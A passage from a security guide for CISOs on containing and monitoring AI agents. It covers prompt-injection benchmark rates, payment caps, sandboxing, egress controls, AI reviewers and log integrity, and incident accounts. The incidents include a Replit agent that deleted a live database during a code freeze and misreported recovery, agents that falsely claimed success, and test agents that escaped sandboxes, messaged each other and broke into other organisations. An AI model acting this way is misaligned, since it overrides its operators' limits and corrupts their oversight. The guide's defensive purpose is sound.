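| Claude Opus 4.5 | Share of individual attacks on a browser agent, with 100 attempts per environment | 8.0%; 1.4% with added safeguards | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Attacks in a restricted coding environment, 200 attempts | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Attacks through a graphical interface, 1 attempt | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
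| Claude Opus 4.6 | Same, within 200 attempts | 78.6%; 57.1% with added safeguards | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A different Gray Swan benchmark, 1 attempt and 100 adaptive attempts | About 0.1% and 5–6% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's indirect injection benchmark, 1 attempt and 15 attempts | 0.5% and 5.5% | Schneier |
| Claude Opus 5 | Same | 0.2% and 2.0% | Schneier |
| Meta's Muse Spark | Same, 15 attempts | 16.5% | Schneier |
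| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | Same, 15 attempts | 20.0% | Schneier |
| Claude Opus 5 | Attacks on a browser agent in 129 scenarios | 3.7%; 0% with added safeguards | The Space Lab |

Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a restricted coding environment, but when it operated a graphical interface, most attackers who kept trying succeeded. A CISO should therefore look for test results from a setting like the one the company plans to use.

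Prompt injection success rates have fallen since then. Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). But it also refused malicious requests less often than any other model in Anthropic's comparison, so a model can get better at resisting hidden instructions without getting better at refusing a malicious user.

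Low rates still leave some risk. If 50 fraudsters each had a 2 per cent chance of succeeding within 15 attempts, one of them would get through on average. The zero in the browser test doesn't prove immunity either, although The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* treats it as close to that. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of what a browser agent meets, zero successes would be compatible with a true rate as high as about 2.3 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Real attackers also choose their targets and change their methods once they learn how a defence works.

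Comparing companies is harder still because they publish different tests. VentureBeat found that Anthropic reports an outside benchmark and its own browser test, while OpenAI reports an internal evaluation of connectors. The Gray Swan benchmark runs the same test on several companies' models, but Anthropic chose to publish that comparison, and its own model came first. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* claims successful attacks on leading models from every provider in office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor sells AI security products, so it benefits from high attack success rates, while Anthropic benefits from low ones.

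The number of attacks in a test can mislead too. Zorz (2026) warns in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that a large collection may contain one attack repeated many times, and reports a finding that training agents on more attacks left them easier to hijack.

### How much harm remains possible

Since some attacks will succeed, the company needs to know what a hijacked or mistaken agent could do. OpenAI uses three measures for this:

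- The reachable surface is the data and systems an agent can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can reach.
- The effective blast radius is the harm still possible after all enforced controls are counted.
- The maximum completed effect is the most consequential outcome the agent can produce before it needs another independent decision.

For the invoice agent, the reachable surface includes the supplier records, the mailbox and the payment system. Suppose the agent can make 200 payments an hour, and the payment system refuses any payment above £5,000. That limit sounds strict, but it allows:

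200 payments an hour × £5,000 = £1 million an hour

If nobody notices for three hours, the company could lose £3 million without a single payment breaking the rule.

Now suppose the payment system also caps payments requested by the agent at £20,000 a day. At full speed, the agent would reach this cap after four payments, in a little over a minute, and any further payment that day would need a person's approval. The cap applies however fast the agent works and whatever its model outputs. An attack that goes unnoticed over a four-day holiday could still cost £80,000, because the cap resets each morning.

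The cap has to cover all copies of the agent combined. If the payment system counted each copy separately, ten copies could pay out £200,000 a day between them.

A low cap also blocks legitimate payments. A company with £300,000 of invoices to pay each day cannot cap its agent at £20,000. It could apply the low cap only to bank accounts that are new or recently changed, where fraud is more likely, and set a higher one for accounts it has paid for years. The higher cap would limit how much the agent could lose by paying long-standing suppliers twice.

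Neither cap covers the supplier records. The blast radius still includes disclosure of every record the agent can read, so the company needs other controls to protect them.

Researchers at the AI Risk Quadrant assessed 100 commercial and publicly available agents and found that 38 per cent could complete irreversible actions before any monitoring could plausibly respond, according to Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026). For those agents, a limit has to be in place before the action starts.

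### What each layer stops

Process and file isolation restricts the programs an agent can run and the files it can open. Anthropic uses different forms for different users because it reasons that a developer can often judge whether a command is safe, while an office worker usually can't and needs a fixed boundary. Its coding agent can run in a sandbox that lets it read files but write only inside the project folder, with no network access by default. Its Cowork product, for office workers, runs the agent's code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The virtual machine has access only to the folders the user has chosen. If a malicious invoice contains an instruction to open the clerk's saved passwords, the isolated agent cannot find the file.

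Isolation need not make an agent slower or more tiresome to use. Anthropic's sandbox cut permission prompts by 84 per cent because users no longer had to approve actions confined to it. In its Managed Agents service, Anthropic separated the model from the container that runs the model's commands. The model could then start before the container was ready, which cut the median wait for a first response by roughly 60 per cent, according to VentureBeat.

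The agent can still misuse whatever is inside the boundary, so the company also needs to control what leaves. Outbound network limits, or egress controls, block connections to any address not on an approved list. They would stop the invoice agent from uploading its list of bank details to a stranger's server. In the February exercise, Anthropic concluded that only these limits and file boundaries would have worked.

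An agent can leak data through an approved address. An outside researcher showed Anthropic that a malicious file could make Cowork send a user's documents to an attacker's account on Anthropic's own service. The network controls allowed the transfer because Cowork needs that service to work. Anthropic now assumes that approving an address grants access to every function available there. It changed the system to accept only requests carrying the session's own token, which prevents the use of an attacker's account. A company that approves a file-sharing site for its agent has the same problem and should restrict the agent to the company's own account there.

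Segmentation divides the internal network so that the agent's machine can connect only to the systems its work requires. It protects the company's other systems from the agent, whereas egress controls keep data from leaving the company. For example, an attacker who takes over the invoice agent's container should not be able to reach the payroll database.

Holding credentials outside the model's context keeps the model from revealing them. Sophos distinguishes this from the stricter goal of keeping credentials out of the agent's runtime altogether. If a password is stored in the agent's container but never enters the prompt, the model provider does not receive it. However, malicious code in the container could still read it. To meet the stricter goal, a separate program outside the container can add the credential to each approved request on its way out. An attacker then has no credential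 to steal from the container, but can still make the agent send harmful requests.

A tool gateway can catch some of those requests by examining each tool call, including the action, the details and the destination, before passing it on. The invoice agent's gateway might allow an email to a supplier but refuse an attachment containing more than one supplier's bank details. Anthropic's proxies can also inspect what a tool returns before the model reads it. But many gateways only route requests to models and track spending, and don't check what the agent does next, notes Shreyans Mehta, chief technology officer of the agent security vendor Cequence, in SecurityInfoWatch's *AI Agent Security Reaches a Turning Point*.

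A gateway is useless if the agent can bypass it. If the invoice agent can run shell commands and connect directly to the payment system, it does not need the gateway's permission, so segmentation has to block that direct connection.

Finally, the affected system can enforce its own limits. The payment system's daily cap applies whether a request goes through the gateway, bypasses it or uses a stolen token. OpenAI recommends placing each control as close as possible to the effect it limits. These limits also still apply if the company changes its model or provider. But the company can set only the limits that the system supports, and an old accounting package may have no daily cap.

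A company should be wary of building these layers itself. Anthropic found that standard virtual machines and containers held up across its products, but its custom network proxy failed.

### A coding agent meets a malicious instruction

OpenAI gives an example in which several layers protect a developer's coding agent against one attack. The agent is allowed to open a draft pull request, a proposed change for others to review, but the repository contains hidden instructions to install an unapproved component and switch off a security test.

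Assume the worst, that the agent obeys:

| What the agent attempts | What stops it | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| Download the unapproved component | The network limit allows only the company's approved package store | A blocked connection in the log |
| Add the component to the project | The repository accepts only components on an approved list | A rejected change |
| Switch off the security test | The repository requires the test and does not let the agent alter that rule | A rejected change |
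| Put its work into production | The agent has no right to merge code | A draft for a person to review |

The agent followed the attacker's injected instructions, but nothing the attacker wanted reached production. A benchmark that counts hijacked agents would record a successful attack, while a CISO who counts harmed systems would not.

The agent may still waste the developer's time or slip a subtler flaw into its draft. The reviewer has to find such a flaw, and these controls won't help if the harmful code uses only approved components and passes every test.

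Many coding agents lack protection of this kind. In the AI Risk Quadrant assessment, coding agents ranked second of ten agent classes for capability and eighth for defence. The best-defended agents were mostly enterprise products that inherited access controls from older platforms. Eugene Neelou, who led the project, told Help Net Security that coding and computer-use agents usually enter companies through individual employees and bypass purchasing checks.

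### Why two safe tools can be unsafe together

The invoice agent has legitimate reasons to read records in the supplier database and to email suppliers, so it is reasonable for each system to allow the call it receives. The harm comes from moving data from the database into an email. A check on either call alone can miss this because neither system has access to the other's half of the transaction.

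Security researchers call it the "lethal trifecta" when an agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can act on the outside world. An attacker can put instructions in the untrusted content that make the agent send the private data out. In the AI Risk Quadrant assessment, 98 of the 100 agents had all three capabilities.

Removing any one of them breaks this route for stealing data, but an agent may need all three for its work. The invoice agent has to read suppliers' invoices, look up their records and answer their questions. The company can narrow the connections instead. It could let the agent send only fixed message templates, without free text or attachments. It could also have a sub-agent that cannot send email read the invoices.

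An agent with ten tools has 45 possible pairs of tools, and one with 20 has 190, not counting chains of three. OpenAI singles out the pairing of a command shell with unrestricted network access, which can bypass controls elsewhere. A security team can't test every pair thoroughly, so it should start with those that combine access to sensitive data with a way to send it out. Removing tools that the agent rarely uses leaves fewer pairs to test.

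Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 128 papers and other documents in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, and their findings support this approach. They conclude that defences for individual components are not enough, and that an agent generally becomes easier to attack as it gains freedom in its tools, memory, data and workflow.

### Identity, containment or the change itself?

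Vendors disagree about which controls should come first. Those that put identity first argue that the other controls depend on knowing which agent is acting. NHIMG, a group that specialises in non-human identities, argues that fixed API keys make an agent much harder to contain. If the invoice agent shares a key with two other programs, a daily cap on that key applies to all three, so the reporting script could use up the agent's allowance.

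Mehta puts runtime containment first. He argues that an identity check happens before the agent acts, and that an agent can make thousands of tool calls in the few minutes a token is valid. He describes agents that had valid credentials throughout, made thousands of legitimate calls, and then began probing for files they hadn't been given access to. He gives no figures for how often this happens.

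Mehta's argument is strongest against companies that check identity only at sign-in, and weaker against a zero trust design, which checks it at every request. He also presents Anthropic, the zero trust researcher Chase Cunningham and his own company, Cequence, as independent sources that reached the same answer. But Cequence sells the approach he recommends, and Anthropic does not rank containment above identity as he suggests. Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026) calls for cryptographic identities and permissions scoped to each task, though it agrees that traditional access controls won't stop agents from misusing legitimate permissions.

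*Enforcing Anthropic’s Zero Trust for AI Agents Framework*, from the identity security alliance IDSA, acknowledges that companies need more than authentication and access control once agents carry out actions.

Ryan McCurdy, a vice president at the database software company Liquibase, told Global Security Mag that a compromised agent and a well-behaved one should face the same controls before their actions reach production. Because these controls apply to the change itself, nobody has to work out whether the agent has been hijacked. A new bank account for a supplier gets the same check whether a clerk, an agent or an attacker asked for it. The approach works well for database changes, which Liquibase sells tools to control, but it doesn't stop an agent from copying 3,000 records, because copying doesn't change them.

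The risk of a change depends partly on who or what makes it, so McCurdy goes too far in saying that its source does not determine its risk. A finance director may have authority to approve a new contract that the invoice agent must never sign. The payment system must identify the requester before it can apply the right rule.

The best order depends on what the company already has. If an agent can already move money using a shared key, the company should first set a cap in the payment system and restrict the agent's network access, because both work before the agent has its own identity. It should then give the agent that identity. If an agent mainly reads data, limiting the changes it can make adds little, and the money is better spent on limiting which data it can access and where it can send that data.

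### What containment cannot do

Containment, like revocation, cannot undo a data leak. A bank may be able to reverse a payment, but an outsider who has received a list of bank details still has it. A company should therefore restrict which sensitive records an agent can read, even if the agent cannot change them.

A boundary can also fail. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that Claude models reached the internet during tests and broke into the systems of three organisations. Buyers often have to rely on a vendor's own claims about its controls. The AI Risk Quadrant researchers found independent verification for only 17 per cent of the defences they credited, and isolation was among the hardest to verify.

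Strong isolation can hide an agent from the company's security software. Anthropic's corporate customers found that their endpoint detection tools could not monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Administrators can export its event logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that these logs do not replace live monitoring.

Tight limits can also push people towards unmanaged agents. If the approved coding agent cannot download a common component, a developer with a deadline may install a different agent on a personal laptop. The approved agent would still have a small blast radius, but the company's total risk would go up.

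OpenAI advises telling operators which boundary blocked a task and what evidence would justify an exception. When a legitimate task exceeds its limits, the agent should pause and request a decision instead of failing without explanation. The company could also track how many exceptions users request and how long each one takes. If developers wait two days for a component that reviewers nearly always approve, the company should add it to the approved list before developers find another way to get it.

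## How can security teams monitor what agents do?

The invoice agent's £20,000 daily payment cap resets each morning, so the loss from a hijacked agent grows until somebody notices. To detect a hijacking, the security team needs records of the agent's actions and a way to pick out the few harmful ones among many ordinary ones.

### What each log shows

Gateway logs can show what an agent attempted and with what authority, according to OpenAI's guide. Endpoint logs can help establish the state of the agent and its machine at the time, and harness logs can often help explain the purpose of the action. The log of the affected resource, such as a payment system, shows whether anything changed.

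| Log | What it shows about a payment | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | The tool call, its destination, the authority behind it and the policy decision | Any action that bypasses the gateway |
| Endpoint | Processes, files and network connections on the agent's machine | The business meaning of an action, and activity inside a virtual machine |
| Harness | The clerk's request, the text the model read and the tools it chose | What a tool does after the call |
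| Resource | The payment itself, with its time, amount and account | Who asked for it and why |

*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a review of 90 studies, distinguishes two ways of collecting these records. Instrumentation inside the harness can capture prompts and plans, but somebody has to build it into each agent. Interception at a boundary, such as a gateway, works without access to the agent's internals. If a vendor hosts the agent, the customer may be able to collect records only at the boundary.

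The resource log matters even when the harness log is detailed, because agents sometimes report work they have not done. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compared agents' claims with the state of the systems they worked on. In tau2-bench, a test of customer-service tasks, agents falsely claimed success in 3 per cent of failed telecoms runs and 45 to 48 per cent of failed runs in some other domains.

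### One record for one payment

OpenAI recommends evidence that connects the person who started the work to the runtime, the task, the action and its effect. For a £900 stationery bill, the linked record might look like this:

| Time | Log | Entry | Linking identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:02 | Sign-in system | The finance clerk starts the task "pay this morning's matched invoices" | Task T-5521 |
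| 09:02 | Endpoint | A copy of AG-014 starts from the approved container image | T-5521, process 3 |
| 09:29 | Harness | The agent matches invoice 7730 to order 4108 and requests a £900 payment | T-5521, process 3, call C-88 |
| 09:30 | Authorisation server | The server issues a five-minute token for the payment system | C-88, token K-301 |
| 09:30 | Gateway | Policy version 12 allows the call without human approval | C-88, K-301 |
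| 09:30 | Payment system | The system checks the order and pays the supplier | C-88, payment P-61204 |
| 09:31 | Ledger | The amount owed to the supplier falls by £900 | P-61204 |

An investigator can trace a ledger entry back to the clerk, or start with the clerk and find every payment the task produced. The policy version shows which rules applied at the time, even if they have since changed. The record should also include refused requests so that responders can tell a blocked attempt from a completed payment.

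The chain breaks if one system drops the identifier. An old payment system may have no field for a call number, but the company could put the number in the payment reference. Matching entries by time and amount is a poor substitute when an agent makes 200 payments an hour.

Putting all the logs into one format helps, but Wang and colleagues warn that entries with the same structure may not mean the same thing. One system might record "success" when it receives a payment request, and another only when the bank confirms the transfer. The researchers also conclude that detailed logs may not be sufficient evidence. A harness log could contain all the text given to the model but omit the permissions in force, which an investigator needs to decide whether the payment was authorised.

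### Why an agent's normal behaviour is hard to define

A behavioural baseline describes usual activity so that software can flag departures from it. A clerk's baseline might cover working hours, the systems used and the number of records opened, while an agent's could cover the order, destinations and cost of its tool calls. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend using baselines or fixed rules to trigger alerts or pauses.

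Baselines work better for people than for agents because a clerk's habits change slowly. An agent may open two records for one invoice and 30 for the next because the second supplier sent a confusing credit note. The agencies point out that even identical prompts can lead to different actions.

After a model update, an agent may do the same work with different tools, so the old baseline produces a burst of false alerts. If the monitoring software then builds a new baseline from live activity, an attack already under way can become part of that baseline. To avoid this, the company can run a fixed set of test invoices through each new version and build the first baseline from those runs.

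An agent following injected instructions may also take only its usual actions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file and send it to the auditor. The agent is allowed to use the email tool, and the auditor is an approved recipient. Detecting the breach requires knowing both where the file's contents came from and what the user asked for.

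Some breaches do not appear in any single run. For example, a calendar agent might offer a colleague different meeting times depending on a private reason for an absence. Each offer would look harmless, and only a comparison between runs would reveal the leak. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) gives a proof that a monitor that sees only one run at a time cannot catch this type of breach. In a test of Claude Sonnet 4.6, the detector mistakenly flagged a leak because one word happened to differ between two otherwise identical offers.

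Baselines remain useful for agents with narrow jobs. The invoice agent normally opens a few supplier records per invoice, so copying 3,000 would stand out. Other checks need no history. For example, Wang and colleagues describe a method that finds looping agents by looking for repeated calls with similar content.

### What detection studies have found

Hossain and colleagues built a monitor to catch breaches like the one involving the auditor's file. It tracks which data went into each file. Before a consequential action, it checks whether the combined effect of that action and the earlier steps would violate the user's original restriction, and returns "allowed", "violation" or "unknown".

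The monitor caught 107 of 120 violations, or 89.2 per cent, and wrongly flagged 5 of 120 harmless cases. It caught 86.2 per cent of violations that depended on earlier steps, but that rate fell to 63.8 per cent with incomplete logs and to 20.0 per cent without the monitor's record of those steps. The cases were scripted variants of only 24 pairs of attack and harmless templates, so the results are weak evidence about other kinds of attack.

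Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier reviewing its coding agent's actions wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees. It missed 5.7 per cent of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out, and 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its user's wishes. With so few real cases, the true miss rate for such cases could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent.

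Claude Code's auto mode did much worse on a harder test, in which the testers deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets next to each other. In a sample of 253 actions, it missed 81.0 per cent of unauthorised actions and wrongly blocked 19.8 per cent of permitted ones, according to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a second-hand summary. Detection rates therefore depend heavily on how obvious the harm is, so a CISO should ask a vendor what the test cases looked like.

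False-alarm rates also depend on the settings. A guard described in *Parallax* (2026) blocked none of 50 legitimate actions at its default settings but 18 of 50 at maximum security. A classifier trained on the text of prompt injections caused 14 of those 18 false alarms by misclassifying ordinary emails and file changes as attacks. The true rate at the default settings could still be as high as about 6 per cent, because the test covered only 50 actions.

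The largest deployment with published figures is OpenAI's monitor for its own coding agents. IT Brief Australia reports that the monitor covered tens of millions of runs in five months and raised about 1,000 moderate alerts, many of them from deliberate internal tests. No alert reached the highest severity. OpenAI says the monitor flagged every case that employees reported separately, but employees probably missed some cases, so the monitor's miss rate is unknown.

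### Ten harmful actions in a million

Suppose a company's agents take one million actions a day, ten of them harmful. A detector catches 99 per cent of harmful actions and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of harmless ones:

10 × 99% ≈ 10 real alerts

999,990 × 0.1% ≈ 1,000 false alerts

The team receives about 1,010 alerts a day, and roughly one in a hundred is real. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take 84 hours, or the full working day of more than ten analysts. Harmful actions are so rare that even an accurate detector produces mostly false alerts, which is known as the base-rate problem.

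The published rates give a larger workload. The table applies them to the same million actions.

| Detector | Harmful actions caught, out of 10 | False alerts |
|---|---|---|
| The hypothetical detector | 9.9 | 1,000 |
| Anthropic's full classifier, using its miss rate on real cases | 8.3 | 4,000 |
| The first stage of Anthropic's classifier alone | 9.3 | 85,000 |
| Hossain and colleagues' monitor | 8.9 | 41,700 |

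These comparisons are rough because each rate comes from a different test and the last monitor is meant only for consequential actions, but they show why Anthropic uses two stages. A fast first check flags 8.5 per cent of harmless actions, and a slower second check reviews only what the first flagged. The second check removes most of the false alarms but also lets more harmful actions through.

Even perfect detection would add only 0.1 real alerts to the daily workload, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01 per cent would remove 900 false ones.

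The team can also rank actions by consequence. Suppose 20,000 of the million could move money, change bank details, alter permissions or release sensitive data, and that these include eight of the ten harmful actions. The same hypothetical detector would then produce two queues:

| Queue | Actions | Harmful actions | Alerts | Real alerts | Review time at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
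| High consequence | 20,000 | 8 | 28 | 8 | 2 hours 20 minutes |
| Everything else | 980,000 | 2 | 982 | 2 | 82 hours |

One analyst can clear the first queue in a morning, and more than a quarter of its alerts are real. Because the queue is short, the team could use a more sensitive setting there. *LumiMAS* (2025), a study of systems with several agents, explains that choosing a threshold always involves a trade-off between missed harm and false alarms.

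Software could filter the second queue before people review it for the two harmful actions. In *SIR-Bench* (2026), an AI agent that triages ordinary security alerts kept 97.1 per cent of the real ones and rejected 73.4 per cent of the false ones. Those rates would reduce the 982 alerts to about 263, though alerts about agents may be harder to judge.

A long queue also brings back approval fatigue. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) includes this effect in its model of human review, so sending a person more alerts does not always catch more harm. What the reviewer sees also matters. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse agents' requests, half of them unsafe. Those who saw a conventional prompt approved 55.0 per cent of the unsafe requests. The figure fell to 32.5 per cent with a full log in time order, and to 24.2 per cent when the screen also stated the combined consequence,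 such as "the attachment was built from raw invoice rows". Most of the improvement came from showing the log, and the further drop from stating the consequence could be due to chance.

### When monitoring can block an action

A monitor can block an action only if the request passes through it and the check finishes before the action takes effect. Hossain and colleagues' monitor added a median of 24 milliseconds per check. In tests with two small open models, it cut the number of malicious runs that caused harm from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one model and from 58 to 7 out of 120 for the other. With the monitor on, each agent also completed four fewer of its 120 harmless runs.

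OpenAI's monitor for its coding agents reviews work afterwards, so it can trigger an investigation but cannot prevent the first harmful action. A company can sometimes give a slow monitor time to act by delaying the effect of an agent's actions. If the payment system releases approved payments only at four o'clock, a ten-minute review can still stop a bad payment. Such a delay would be impractical for an agent that answers customers in a live chat.

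The company also has to decide what happens when the monitor lacks evidence. When logs were incomplete, blocking every "unknown" verdict reduced the share of harmless runs completed to 76.7 per cent. Hossain and colleagues suggest passing such cases to a person and telling them what evidence is missing. For a £900 payment to a long-standing supplier, it may be enough to record the gap, but a change to a supplier's bank details should wait until a person has reviewed it.

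A blocked agent may try another way to complete its task. Anthropic's auto mode tells the agent why it refused the action and lets it try something safer, but hands control back to the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. If no user is present, it ends the process. Repeated refusals are a useful alert because they may mean that someone has hijacked the agent or that a rule is blocking legitimate work.

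### AI reviewers and the errors they share

Claude Code's auto mode is an AI reviewer, a model that approves or refuses another model's actions. It is now the default mode for terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Administrators can set a different default or turn auto mode off.

The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot talk the reviewer into a bad decision, and removes the tools' output so that hidden instructions cannot reach the reviewer. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but treated a vague request as permission. The invoice agent's reviewer would make a similar mistake if it read "sort out this supplier's invoices" as approval to change the supplier's bank details.

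Anthropic compared the reviewer with human testers and found that it caught far more of the dangerous commands than they did. The testers stopped only six that the reviewer had allowed, so a tired person checking the same prompts would add little. But the commands in that study were clearly dangerous, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

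A reviewer and an agent built on similar models may make the same mistakes. If two reviewers each miss 17 per cent of harmful actions and their errors are independent, about 3 per cent get past both. If they always miss the same actions, the second reviewer adds nothing. Companies rarely know how much their reviewers' errors overlap, so they should test the reviewers together as well as separately.

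In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) also found that models judged an action more leniently when it appeared earlier in the conversation as their own work than when it was presented in a new conversation. This held across four sets of coding and tool-use tasks. Merely telling the model that it had produced the action did not have this effect. A simple remedy is to send each action to the reviewer in a new conversation. Khullar and colleagues also warn that tests on fixed examples can make a monitor look more reliable than it will be when it judges its own actions.

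Simpler software sometimes does better than AI judges. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, classifiers based on word frequencies caught four to eight times as many false claims of success as the best AI judge, for the same amount of human review. For payments, comparing the agent's report with the ledger works better still.

### Keeping the logs trustworthy and private

An attacker who controls an agent will want to hide what it did. The agencies advise companies to give agents no write access to logs and to require a person to approve any request to delete logs. The harness still has to send log entries, so they should go to a separate collector that accepts new entries and refuses changes to old ones.

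The collector can also make tampering visible by storing each entry with a hash, a short code computed from that entry and the previous hash. If someone edits an old entry, the later hashes no longer match. The company should keep a copy of the latest hash elsewhere, because an intruder with full control of the collector could recalculate all of them. *Agent-Native Telemetry* (2026) proposes a related design, an append-only ledger of authenticated changes to each system's state. The design is partly a response to log-scanning fees, which can reach tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars a month for continuous checks across a large fleet of machines.

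These methods protect an entry only after the collector receives it. A hijacked runtime can send false entries, which the collector will then preserve. The agencies therefore recommend several independent monitoring systems that check agents' reports against system logs. If the harness's log records a £900 payment and the bank's log records £4,900, the security team knows that something is wrong even though neither log has been altered.

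Detailed logs also create a privacy risk. If the harness log keeps every prompt, it becomes a second copy of the suppliers' emails and bank details, which analysts without access to the originals may be able to read. OpenAI recommends keeping references and details of each decision, but as little of the content as possible. For example, the log could hold an email's reference number and the last four digits of an account number.

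But an investigator who suspects a prompt injection will need the full text. The company could keep it encrypted in a separate store for a few weeks and open it only for an approved investigation. Messages between agents need the same protection, because they can expose sensitive data that never appears in the final output, according to research that Wang and colleagues describe. If an outside provider runs the AI reviewer, whatever the reviewer reads leaves the company. The logs also show how each clerk works, so the company should decide beforehand whether managers may use them to judge performance.

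### Stated reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a harness can log it. This log can help an investigator find the document that misled an agent. But the model generates its reasoning in the same way as any other output, and the reasoning may not describe what determined the action. In tau2-bench, Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model that reasons at length, had the highest rate of false success claims, at 79 per cent. Its reasoning often justified the claim that the task was complete instead of checking it.

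Software that reconstructs an agent's reasoning from its logs adds its own interpretation and, as Wang and colleagues point out, can introduce statements the agent never produced.

The agencies recommend flagging when an agent's behaviour differs from its stated intentions. Anthropic regards checks on actions and reasoning as complementary. Checking actions can stop a harmful payment whatever the model wrote beforehand, while checking reasoning may reveal a harmful plan whose first steps look innocent.

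An investigator should treat the agent's reasoning as a lead and look for confirmation elsewhere. If the invoice agent wrote that a supplier had confirmed its new bank account by telephone, the investigator would look for a record of the call and check whether the agent could make or receive calls.

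## What did the agent incidents of 2025 and 2026 show?

In two widely reported incidents during ordinary business use in 2025, an attacker stole a website chatbot's access tokens and a coding agent deleted a live database. In 2026, agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing for hacking ability broke into other organisations' systems. Most of the evidence comes from the organisations involved, several of which have published detailed timelines.

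### The theft of Drift's tokens

Drift is an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. Its vendor, Salesloft, runs the software and holds tokens that connect it to each customer's other systems. For many customers, those systems include Salesforce, where companies keep sales and support records.

The security firm Mandiant traced the intrusion to March 2025, according to Salesloft's *Trust Center*. The attacker got into the account where Salesloft stores its code, moved from there into Drift's cloud environment and took customers' tokens. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that from 8 to 18 August the attacker used the tokens to export data from many companies' Salesforce accounts, then searched it for passwords and keys. Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations,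 according to Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration*.

According to these accounts, the chatbot's model was not involved in the theft, and Salesforce itself had no flaw. Salesforce accepted the requests because the tokens were valid.

Cloudflare (2025), a network services company that used Drift, reported that the attacker first logged in to its Salesforce account on 12 August and spent several days working out how many records the account held and how many requests it would accept. On 17 August the attacker copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job to hide the theft. Cloudflare later reconstructed what happened from other logs.

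The export took three minutes, which was too little time for any analyst to review an alert and stop it. The earlier logins gave Cloudflare five days to notice an unfamiliar address using Drift's credential, but it learned of the attack only when Salesforce and Salesloft notified it on 23 August. It found 104 of its API tokens in the stolen text, replaced them all and told affected customers on 2 September. Drift's credential also gave too much access, since a chatbot that passes on visitors' questions is unlikely to need to export every support case in bulk.

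Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August. Salesloft's notice that day asked customers to reconnect Drift but did not say that the old tokens had been stolen, according to Krebs on Security (2025). A customer could have taken it for routine maintenance and seen no reason to search its logs. Google published its warning six days later. On 28 August, Larsen and colleagues told customers to treat every token connected to Drift as compromised, because the attacker had also read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

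Revocation was also uneven, because Salesloft could invalidate the OAuth tokens centrally but customers who had connected other applications with API keys had to revoke those keys themselves. Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September and restored it on 16 September. As a precaution, Salesforce also disconnected Salesloft's main sales product. This left the product's customers without up-to-date sales forecasts, although investigators found no sign of data theft from it.

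The attacker also tried a stolen token on Okta's Salesforce account. The attempt failed because the account accepted connections only from approved network addresses, according to Okta's *The Salesloft incident*. Okta is a vendor, but the control it credits is an ordinary network restriction. CyberScoop reports that many companies don't use such restrictions because setting them up takes manual work and information from every vendor involved.

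### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with the coding agent from Replit, which also hosts its users' software. The agent deleted his production database during a code freeze he had declared, despite repeated instructions not to make changes, according to the AI Incident Database's *Replit* entry.

Lemkin found the damage himself and posted about it on 18 July. The agent wrongly told him that rolling back to an earlier version would not restore the data. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually, but in a post reproduced by LatestLY, he said the rollback worked. According to Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack, a rollback includes database changes. A company should use documentation and practice to learn how to restore its data, since an agent that has just caused the damage may give bad advice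 about repairing it.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied two days after Lemkin's post. He confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted production data and said this "should never be possible". Replit began separating its users' development and production databases automatically. It also improved its rollback system and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything.

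The freeze was only an instruction. If the agent's credentials had worked only on the development database, it could have ignored the instruction without harming the live database. Masad's statement confirms the deletion, but much of the rest of the account comes from Lemkin's posts and screenshots, including his claim that the agent invented test results.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. The agents could run commands inside a sandbox and fetch software from an internal package service, but had no direct internet access. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI sells, also took part, with reduced safeguards.

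The package service was the weak point. Many research workloads shared one credential for it, and agents in separate tests began using the service to leave each other messages. They also found previously unknown flaws in the service that let them reach the internet through it.

OpenAI had at least three warnings before the break-in, which began on 11 July, and another alert after it:

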